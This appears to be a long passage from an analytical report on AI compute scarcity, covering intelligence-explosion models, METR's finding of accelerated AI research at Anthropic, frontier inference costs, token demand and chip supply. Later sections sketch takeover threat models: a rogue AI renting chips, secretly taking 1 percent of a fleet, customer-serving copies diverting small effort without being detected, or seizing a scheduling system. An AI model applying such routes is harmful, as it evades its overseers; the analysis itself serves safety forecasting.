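If AI does the research, each improvement could help produce the next. Forethought puts the main delay in this loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks under what conditions the loop would keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. He calls such acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion.

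Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks. He counts improvement on a task that AI could already do as a gain in efficiency. For research work, efficiency in this sense is close to the inverse of c. He draws this distinction because earlier models of AI progress treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He finds that implausible, since it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

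In his model, technology advances according to

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as much research done at once may bring less than twice the progress. The exponent β captures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. Efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Finally, σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

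efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, automated tasks become almost free, but research is still limited by how quickly people can do the rest. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise total output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can do more and more tasks, but the same chips have to run all of them, so the automated workforce never grows enough to keep progress accelerating.

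Nobody can measure λ, η and β separately, because A has no natural unit. Tadepalli avoids this problem by showing that, under steady growth, efficiency returns equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In natural logarithms, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so the returns are 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At the central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round.

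He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to better software. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The 60 percent estimate rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. At the low end of his range for that estimate, about 30 percent, capability returns would still be about 1.4.

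Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. In 37 percent only the capability condition held, in 7 percent only the efficiency condition held, and in 7 percent neither did. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of draws. Acceleration occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

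That growth rate is poorly known. Tadepalli gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for inference and the other half to three estimates of training efficiency, one for image recognition. The inference estimate alone would put efficiency returns at about 1.4, while the estimate of gains independent of scale would put them at 0.1. Other researchers' central estimates of the returns to software research range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

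The model also leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments. Counting this computing as part of research effort would raise the growth of effort from 0.86 to 1.15 a year and lower efficiency returns to 0.8. Tadepalli uses the higher growth figure only as the end of a range. Gundlach and colleagues also count distillation as algorithmic progress, so their estimate includes savings that developers achieved by using more training compute. Tadepalli corrects his capability estimate for growth in training compute, but not his efficiency estimate, even though his question assumes a fixed stock of chips.

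Both corrections would lower efficiency returns, probably to below 1. However, the model does not cover research that AI has fully automated. It also counts superhuman judgement about which research to pursue only as an efficiency gain, while other forecasters expect that judgement to drive much of the acceleration. The evidence is too weak to rule out a self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, but it gives little reason to expect one by default.

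### How much AI already speeds up research

A single lasting increase in the pace of research would be enough to shorten a protection window, even if efficiency gains did not keep accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether such an increase has begun. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

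The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

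The index tracks how capable Anthropic's models are, whatever they cost to run, so it does not measure inference efficiency. A higher score can come from a larger model or from longer reasoning, and both raise the computing needed per copy. Scores could therefore rise twice as fast while the computing needed for any fixed ability fell no faster than before. Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress would come closer to measuring that decline. METR saw them, but Anthropic redacted them from the public report, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

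A small pilot experiment bears more directly on efficiency work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up inference takes similar skills, but the pilot compares two AI models on one task, so it cannot show how many such improvements remain.

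Tadepalli disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and that counting those chips reduces AI's share to less than half. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

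If AI doubled the effective amount of research labour while research compute stayed the same, progress would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the pace without more compute would take about 3.5 times as much labour. A chip shortage could therefore slow the search for efficiency gains as well as limit how many copies of an AI can run.

Others expect the acceleration to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Both arguments extend a trend that is about a year old, and Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing during that time.

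Faster research would matter a great deal even without compounding. If AI doubled the pace of efficiency research, the yearly gain on a fixed stock of chips would rise from threefold to ninefold, and Kidd's thousandfold cost premium would last about three years instead of more than six. If AI doubled only the labour and research compute stayed fixed, Greenblatt's formula would give a gain of about fivefold a year, and the premium would last a little over four years.

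## Does the rising cost of the best models cancel the savings?

Once models have an ability, the price of using it falls several-fold a year. But the AI most likely to attempt a takeover is the best one available, and the best model costs more to run every year. If each new model needs more computing per copy than the last, a chip shortage might keep the number of dangerous copies low, however cheap older models become.

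### How fast frontier cost is rising

For each of their three benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run the record-setting models on the whole test. This frontier cost rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, even though tokens generally became cheaper. If, for example, tokens become ten times cheaper but the next gain in score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

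The range is based on only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. The data also cover the months when reasoning models first appeared and token use jumped, and a jump that large may not happen again.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the test held constant to see how much progress depends on higher spending. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the yearly rise in the logit of the score dropped from 1.30 to 0.68, so about half of the rise was associated with higher spending. The odds of a correct answer rose 3.7-fold a year as spending grew, but would only have doubled at constant cost. The drop in the yearly logit rise was much smaller on the AIME questions (2.6 to 2.2) and on SWE-bench Verified (1.10 to 0.89).

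Even the GPQA Diamond result is shaky. Among the seven record-setters alone, holding cost constant made no difference to the rate of progress.

### Ord's case for a lasting cost

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord argues that this training helps mainly by teaching the model to use a longer chain of reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

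In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model he assumes Anthropic built it from. He split the improvement into the gain when both models write equally long answers and the gain from writing longer ones.

| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
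|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers took up to 30 times as many tokens. A developer can spread training costs over all its customers, but the cost of longer answers grows with every customer and, in Ord's words, "can't be made up in volume".

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord argues that increasing reinforcement-learning compute improves models much less efficiently than letting them reason for longer. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he inferred that 100 times as much inference compute raises an AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. Scores rose only half as steeply with reinforcement-learning compute, so the same gain would take 10,000 times as much. Developers could make increases that large only because they had started with very little reinforcement learning. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested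 that reinforcement learning took as much compute as the rest of Grok 4's training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in October 2025 that developers could get few further gains from reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total training compute, and that longer reasoning was the main way left to turn compute into ability.

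By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since that month as before it. Ord had allowed for this possibility in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session in February 2026. He wrote that his concern was exploding costs, which a benchmark that ignores cost might not show. METR's index ignores cost, so the acceleration is evidence against a general slowdown but not against his claim about expense.

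In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what AI models cost per hour of human work. He took a METR chart of how long a task each model could complete at a given budget, and divided the budget by the time a skilled person would need. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, the cost rose to $13 an hour for Grok 4, $120 for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks and $350 for o3. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He cautioned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, so the true figures could be several times lower.

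### Larger tasks or dearer work?

The bill per task can rise without a rise in c. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, pointed out that models now do tasks that would also take a person longer. If a model uses twice the computing on a job that would take a person twice as long, it still uses the same computing per hour of human work. The number of human-equivalents that a stock of chips can run falls only if computing rises relative to the human cost. Greenblatt, who writes for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came without such a rise.

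Ord replied that the most economical hourly rate could still rise from one model to the next, and that newer OpenAI models did not beat older ones at every budget. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show what happens when someone cuts an agent off early, which is a poor guide to what it could do if it planned for a small budget. GPT-5, for example, often did not submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out. Ord accepted this point.

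METR's public data on individual runs support Greenblatt. When a leading model succeeds at a task near its time horizon, the run typically costs about 3 percent of what a person would charge, and that share has not risen as horizons have grown. Ord's method gives higher figures because the budget a model needs to reach its full horizon also pays for successes on much longer tasks. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while his method implies more than $10. The 3 percent figure is probably too low for typical work, since models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. But this bias would hide an upward trend only if it had grown over time.

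Larger tasks cannot explain the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found, because every model answered the same benchmark questions. The best models have therefore used more computing for the same work on exams, though from a very low starting point. METR's software tasks resemble a takeover attempt more closely than exams do, and the cost per unit of work on those tasks shows no clear rise.

### A task that first costs $50,000

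In a February 2026 reply to Ord for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that a new ability may be expensive at first but disputes that it stays expensive. Every model in Ord's cost comparison was among the best available when it came out, so the comparison cannot show how cheap the same ability later became.

Denain's example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Denain very roughly estimated the general trend at 5- to 10-fold a year.

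He also imagined an AI that could copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. The table shows how that price would change over three years at both ends of his range. The last column shows what a task would cost on the best model of the day if that cost tripled each year, the low end of the range Gundlach and colleagues found.

| Years since the ability appeared | Same ability, 5-fold fall | Same ability, 10-fold fall | Best model of the day, 3-fold rise |
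|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $500 | $450,000 |
| 3 | $400 | $50 | $1,350,000 |

Ord's claim is about the last column, and Denain's is about the middle two. An AI with $50 million could pay for 1,000 of these tasks when models could first do them. Three years later, the same money would pay for between 125,000 and a million of them, but only 37 on the latest model.

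The delay depends on how far the starting price is above the level that matters. If the price starts P times too high and falls by a factor of r each year, the delay in years is

delay = ln P ÷ ln r

Suppose a person would do the $50,000 job for $5,000. The AI matches that price after one year if its cost falls tenfold a year, and after 17 months if it falls fivefold a year. On a fixed stock of chips, with the cost falling threefold a year, it takes just over two years. Ord concedes the basic point when he writes that people would have to wait "some additional period of time" for costs to come down.

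Denain gives two reasons the fall in cost might slow. Below some size, a model may be unable to do general agent work however well its developer trains it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured savings may overstate the real ones. But at the rates Roodman and Bye found for new abilities, the $50,000 task would cost about $140 after two years.

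The high cost of the best models can therefore delay mass copying of a newly dangerous AI, but it does not prevent it. Part of the delay may also arise because extra inference makes the dangerous ability available earlier. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a version of Ord's essay on AI policy, gives a rule of thumb that ten times more inference is worth about as much as five times more pre-training (the initial stage of training, on large amounts of text). By that rule, a hundredfold increase in inference would be worth 25 times more pre-training, or two years of growth at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

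By that rule, a developer who pays the hundredfold premium gets the ability two years sooner than one who waits for a bigger training run. The premium disappears after two years if costs fall tenfold a year, after almost three if they fall fivefold, and after a little over four if the stock of chips is fixed. Cheap copies therefore arrive at about the same time as the bigger training run would have delivered them in the fastest case, and about two years later in the slowest. The expensive copies arrive two years earlier in every case, which gives people time to study a dangerous system but also exposes them to it sooner.

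### If only the newest model is dangerous

The objection is harder to answer if defences keep improving. Suppose that companies and governments, perhaps using newer models themselves, can always make last year's AI harmless, however many copies are running. Then only the newest model can threaten anyone, and the price of older abilities no longer matters. In the copies relation, c would always be the computing needed by the latest and most expensive system.

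On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, scarcity would then get worse. Each dollar buys around 30 percent more computing every year, so a 3- to 18-fold rise in price means that computing rises about 4- to 23-fold. If the world's stock of chips triples in the same year, the number of copies of the newest model it can run falls by between a quarter and seven-eighths.

The faster of those rates cannot last long. In January 2025, a leading model cost about 30 cents per question on GPQA Diamond. If that price rose 18-fold a year, the best model would cost about $1,750 per question three years later, far more than an expert would charge. Once customers refuse to pay more, computing per copy can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, and the number of copies rises again as the stock of chips expands.

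Model growth may also slow. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, estimates very roughly that the largest practical models had 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will have 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, with each tenfold increase taking twice as long as the one before. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate and the computing power needed to run each copy grew in proportion to model size, the number of copies of the newest model that could run at once would fall by almost 40 percent between 2026 and 2028, then nearly quadruple by 2032. This is a rough guide, because the share of parameters in use and the length of the reasoning can also change.

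Defenders would also have to act quickly. On Epoch AI's overall capability index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. If defences take a year to catch up with a new model, anyone with enough chips can probably run an open-weight equivalent for several months before those defences are ready.

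The number of copies keeps growing while defenders work. If it starts at N₀ and grows by a factor of g each year, and defences take d years to catch up, the largest number of copies they have to face is

N₀ × g^d

With the world's chips tripling and efficiency improving threefold each year, g is 9. A six-month lag triples the number of copies, a one-year lag multiplies it by 9, and a two-year lag by 81. In this case, scarcity helps most when the new model starts out expensive and defences catch up within months.

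Some parts of a takeover attempt also wouldn't need the newest model. An AI could use that model for planning and leave routine work to older ones, which would still be useful as labour even if defences could stop them acting alone. If 5 percent of the work required the new model and the rest could run on a hundredth of the compute, the whole job would take about 6 percent of the compute needed to run it all on the new model, so the same chips could do almost 17 times as much work.

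## Does growing demand absorb the compute that efficiency frees?

A rogue AI can use the computing that efficiency frees only if nobody else takes it first. If running a copy of a model takes a third as many chips as it used to, customers may order three times as much work. Data centres would then be as full as before, and the rogue AI would find no more idle chips.

### When cheaper tokens fill more chips

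The economist William Stanley Jevons described this pattern in British coal in the 1860s. Better steam engines burned less coal for the same work, which made steam power worth using in more places, and total coal use rose. Economists now call a rise in resource use caused by greater efficiency the Jevons effect.

Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1 percent. If the elasticity is a constant ε and the price of a token falls by a factor of k, then

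tokens used grow by a factor of k^ε

money spent changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1)

Spending therefore rises only if ε is above 1. The number of chips in use also depends on why the price fell. If each token needs 1/m as much computation, chip use is multiplied by k^ε ÷ m. The table shows the results of a tenfold price cut.

| Elasticity | Tokens used | Money spent | Chips used, if computation per token falls tenfold | Chips used, if it falls threefold |
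|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.32 times | 1.05 times |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged | 3.3 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10.5 times |

In the last column, the rest of the price cut comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, a split close to the one Gundlach and colleagues found on the AIME questions. Chip use then rises at any elasticity above about 0.48, so sellers can use more chips while earning much less revenue.

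Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, imagines a bank with a $2 million budget for AI contract review. If token prices fall to a tenth, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts and still spends $2 million, because no manager wants to request a bigger budget for a product that got cheaper. Demand in this example has a price elasticity of exactly one. Dubach grants that very cheap tokens might also lead developers to build agents that call a model hundreds of times per task, which would raise the elasticity.

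Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model there at different prices. The researchers compared daily use across hosts of an identical model, allowing for speed and for lasting differences between hosts. A 1 percent lower price went with 1.11 percent more tokens, and the standard error implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Part of that response is customers switching hosts, which adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity of the whole market should be lower. The researchers read this as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run.

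They leave open the long-run response, which would matter over the length of a protection window. Daily price changes cannot show what a company does after a year of building products around cheap tokens. Some of their other findings suggest that buyers do not simply keep the savings. The average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, even though the price of any given level of ability fell sharply, because customers moved to better models. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, total use rose roughly in step with use of the new model, with little sign that customers were leaving other models for it. By contrast, customers of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly switched from the previous Sonnet.

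### How many tokens the world's chips could write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares demand with what Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 and GB300 chips could supply if they all ran a single model, Kimi K2.6. About 3.4 million of these chips existed at the end of 2025, making up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The calculation assumes they are all in racks of 72. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was the most capable open-weight model in May 2026, about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025.

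A model handles a request in two stages. Reading the prompt keeps the chips' arithmetic units busy, while writing the answer is limited mostly by how fast they can fetch the parameters and the record of each conversation from memory. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI puts the arithmetic at 1.5 milliseconds per user. Fetching takes 869 milliseconds for the parameters, however many users share them, plus half a millisecond per user. The software can read the next batch's prompts while the current batch waits for memory, so a rack serving B users needs

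time per batch = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The two terms are equal at about 870 users, and beyond that the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second regardless of how many users are waiting. Real racks produce fewer. Epoch AI added speculative decoding to the calculation and fitted it to 111 test runs of a nearly identical model, in which the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. The resulting estimate for a GB200 rack was about 400,000 tokens a second.

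The table gives the totals for all the racks. The last column shows how many streams of text could run at once, calculated by dividing each total by 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
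| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

Capacity drops fortyfold between the first row and the last because the model compares each token with all the text before it. An agent on a long project rereads a lot of text, so the lower rows better indicate the capacity a takeover attempt would have.

Epoch AI estimates that, for a model of fixed size, this capacity grows 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. The chips' total memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so arithmetic speed sets the limit in the long run.

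### Is demand outrunning supply?

Demand is harder to measure. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing around tenfold a year. Epoch AI also extrapolated from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all used tokens at those rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second.

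Epoch AI concluded that a compute shortage was probably near, particularly for agents with long prompts, because demand was growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. It expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Anthropic was already reducing its customers' quotas at peak hours.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It does not know how large the models behind the tokens are, whether prompts have grown longer, or how much of the growth came from price cuts. The comparison also leaves out gains in model efficiency, which matter most for the scarcity argument. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year while hardware capacity grows 3.4-fold, the world's capacity to supply that ability grows about tenfold a year, as fast as measured demand.

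The figures from Google and Exponential View also count only tokens that providers served. Tenfold growth in this count therefore means that providers found the capacity to produce those tokens, whether through smaller models, better software or chips moved from other work. The count doesn't measure how many more tokens customers would have bought if more had been available.

Providers were also well below the limit in Epoch AI's calculation. If the 5 billion tokens a second included eight input tokens for each output token, the output was about 560 million a second, less than 3 percent of the 20 billion in the table's first row. At the two growth rates, demand would take more than three years to close that gap. The shortage customers faced in 2026 probably came largely from factors the calculation leaves out, such as training, research, longer prompts and models bigger than Kimi K2.6.

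Google's growth may also have been slower than tenfold. Dubach puts it at 6.7-fold a year across all products and 4.6-fold for the models it sells directly to developers. OpenRouter's traffic grew about 27-fold a year, from half a trillion tokens a week to 128 trillion in 20 months. But it started from a very small base, and a marketplace can also grow by winning customers from other sellers. Even the slowest of these rates is faster than the growth in chips.

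### Falling token prices and rising chip rents

Chip rents rose during 2026, as a shortage would suggest, but token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, November 30, 2026). Token use surged while growth in spending slowed sharply. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Data from Ramp, which tracks business spending through its corporate cards, show how abrupt the slowdown was. Average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that by September the average price had fallen 41 percent from its March peak, to $0.68 per million tokens, and that growth in use, led by cheaper models, might not offset the price cuts. In *New Fronts in the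 AI Trade Part 1*, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), found that spending reached a new peak in October, only 1.65 percent above September's level, while the price per token fell 21 percent in a month.

Kharazian told Phillips that the heaviest users of AI were slowing their spending the most. Ramp's monthly figures only partly support this. Among the top 1 percent of firms, median spending per employee fell 9.7 percent in August but rose 9 percent in October, to $10,200 a month. Ramp's data also miss large contracts that companies sign directly with AI developers. Tunguz (2026) notes in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* that Anthropic's revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and that nearly half of it comes through channels that corporate card data do not capture.

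Other data also show use growing faster than spending. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), customers bought 79 percent more tokens in November than in October at an average price 39 percent lower, so they spent only 8 percent more. The article does not name the source of its data. It reports that spending grew 40 percent in October, so its data must cover very different customers from Ramp's.

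Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* fell from $0.79 to $0.65 per million tokens in the week to November 21. It had been $1.62 over the summer, according to Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*. Silicon Data weights each model's price by usage, so the index falls when customers switch to cheaper models, even if no prices change.

GPU rents rose instead. EconoTimes reports that in November they rose 6.7 percent for the H100 and 10.9 percent for the newer B200. Tunguz says that rents at smaller cloud companies rose 48 percent over the past year, and that CoreWeave, one of the largest of these companies, charges 30 to 50 percent more when customers renew their leases.

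These movements are compatible because

price per token = chip rent × chip time per token × the seller's markup

If the price fell 39 percent in November while B200 rents rose 10.9 percent, chip time and markup together shrank by about 45 percent in one month. A threefold efficiency gain over a year works out to only about 9 percent a month. Price cuts and a shift to small models probably explain most of the rest. EconoTimes reports that use of two models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, rose.

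Tunguz calculates that each 1 percent fall in price brings 4.3 percent more tokens on Ramp and 6.8 percent more on OpenRouter, which would imply a very strong Jevons effect. But he attributes all the growth in use to price cuts, even though models also improved and more companies adopted them. His figures are also slightly inconsistent. From January 2025 to November 2026, he has Ramp's customers spending 29 times as much on 85 times as many tokens, which implies that the price fell by two-thirds, yet he reports a fall of just over half. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues covers a much shorter horizon but isolates the effect of price far better.

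Rising chip rents show that demand outgrew supply, but cheap tokens may not be the reason. Developers also rent chips for training, and supply was strained because memory prices soared in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some operators to delay or abandon new installations.

The rental data are also inconsistent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October, almost 30 percent above the price in actual deals. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Still, most measures show rents rising even as the stock of chips grew more than threefold a year and each chip did more work. For most of 2026, demand therefore seems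 to have absorbed the computing that efficiency freed.

### What a busy fleet keeps out

High rents directly limit a rogue AI that has to rent its chips. If rents rise 48 percent a year while the computing needed to run a copy falls to a third each year, the cost of running a copy falls by only about half each year. An AI that could afford 1,000 copies at first could afford about 8,300 after three years on the same budget. If a dollar instead bought 30 percent more computing each year, the AI could afford about 59,000. Demand would have to triple rents every year to stop the number of copies from growing.

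Renting is still not very expensive in absolute terms. If each copy uses half an H100, running 10,000 copies for a year costs about $136 million at Silicon Data's November price of $3.10 per H100-hour. It would cost about four times as much at the Amazon price of $12 an hour in caseymilkweed's estimate.

Growing demand could also make compute theft easier to detect. A hidden copy of an AI on an idle chip costs the owner little more than electricity, but on a busy chip it displaces a paying customer. If an AI secretly took 1 percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it could run 34,000 copies, and OpenAI would lose chip time worth about $1.3 million a day at November's rental prices. A company already turning customers away has a strong reason to find out where that capacity went.

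This protects people from an AI that needs additional chips, but much less from one that customers are paying to run. High demand for a model gives it a large share of the chips (s in the copies relation), and a Jevons effect adds more copies as each one gets cheaper. Much of the traffic goes to the newest models. In early September, frontier models such as Opus, Fable and Sol accounted for 45 percent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought.

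Serving customers keeps those copies occupied. Each one sees only its own task, and a customer may check the result, so a million copies answering requests shouldn't be counted as a million working on a takeover. But they could put a little of their effort into something else. If half of OpenAI's fleet served customers at half an H100 per copy, it would run 1.7 million copies. One percent of their effort would equal the work of 17,000 people. No chips would go missing, and few customers would notice answers 1 percent longer than necessary. This scattered effort is worth less than 17,000 dedicated copies, because the copies serving customers cannot easily share what they learn. Monitoring might also catch some of it, though measuring how busy the chips are would not.

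A developer also does not have to outbid anyone for chips it already controls. It loses revenue by moving them to other work, but it can do so quickly, as Anthropic's cuts to peak-hour quotas show. A developer that expected automated research to be worth more than subscriptions could reassign much of its computing capacity, and so could an AI that gained control of the scheduling system. Customers would notice if their service slowed or stopped, but they might blame a technical fault or an ordinary shortage.

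Even a fleet that is full at peak hours has spare capacity at other times, which is why Anthropic rewards customers who work off-peak. If a fleet sized for the peak is 80 percent busy on average over a day, a fifth of its capacity is free. An AI that can pause its copies and resume them later could use that capacity without displacing anyone.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI developers will outbid other chip users, but even a very tight market only delays growth in the number of copies a rogue AI can run. Suppose competition for chips leaves the AI with 1 percent of the chips it could otherwise use. This is a one-time, 100-fold reduction in the number of copies. If the number of copies that the world's chips can run grows ninefold a year, an AI whose share stays at 1 percent makes up the loss in about two years. To keep its number of copies from growing, competition would have to cut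 its share to about 0.1 percent after one year and 0.01 percent after two.

Customers' spending also funds future chips. By Dubach's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle made $560 billion of capital investments in the first three quarters of 2026. If customers then buy less than these companies expected, the chips will still exist and the price of renting them will fall. A slump in demand could therefore let an outsider rent a large amount of cheap computing within months, far sooner than anyone could build it.

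## How much computing does one human-equivalent copy need?

Published estimates of how many AI workers a given stock of chips could run differ by factors of thousands. Much of the disagreement is about c, the computing needed per copy, because researchers measure one person's work differently. Some compare an AI's tokens with the words a person types, reads or thinks. Others compare its computation with a brain's, or consider how much computing an AI uses to finish a job that takes a person a day.

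### Words typed, read and thought

A person typing at an average speed of 52 words a minute produces about 1.2 tokens a second, and a person reading at 238 words a minute takes in 5.3. A generous estimate for everything a person says, writes and thinks is ten words a second, or about 13 tokens. By these measures, chips that generate 13 million tokens a second could do the work of between 1 million and 11 million people.

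Human thinking is the closest match for a model that reasons in text, but estimates of how fast people think in words vary widely. One estimate for inner speech is 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 a second. Epoch AI uses 380 words a minute, which is about 8.4 tokens a second, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.

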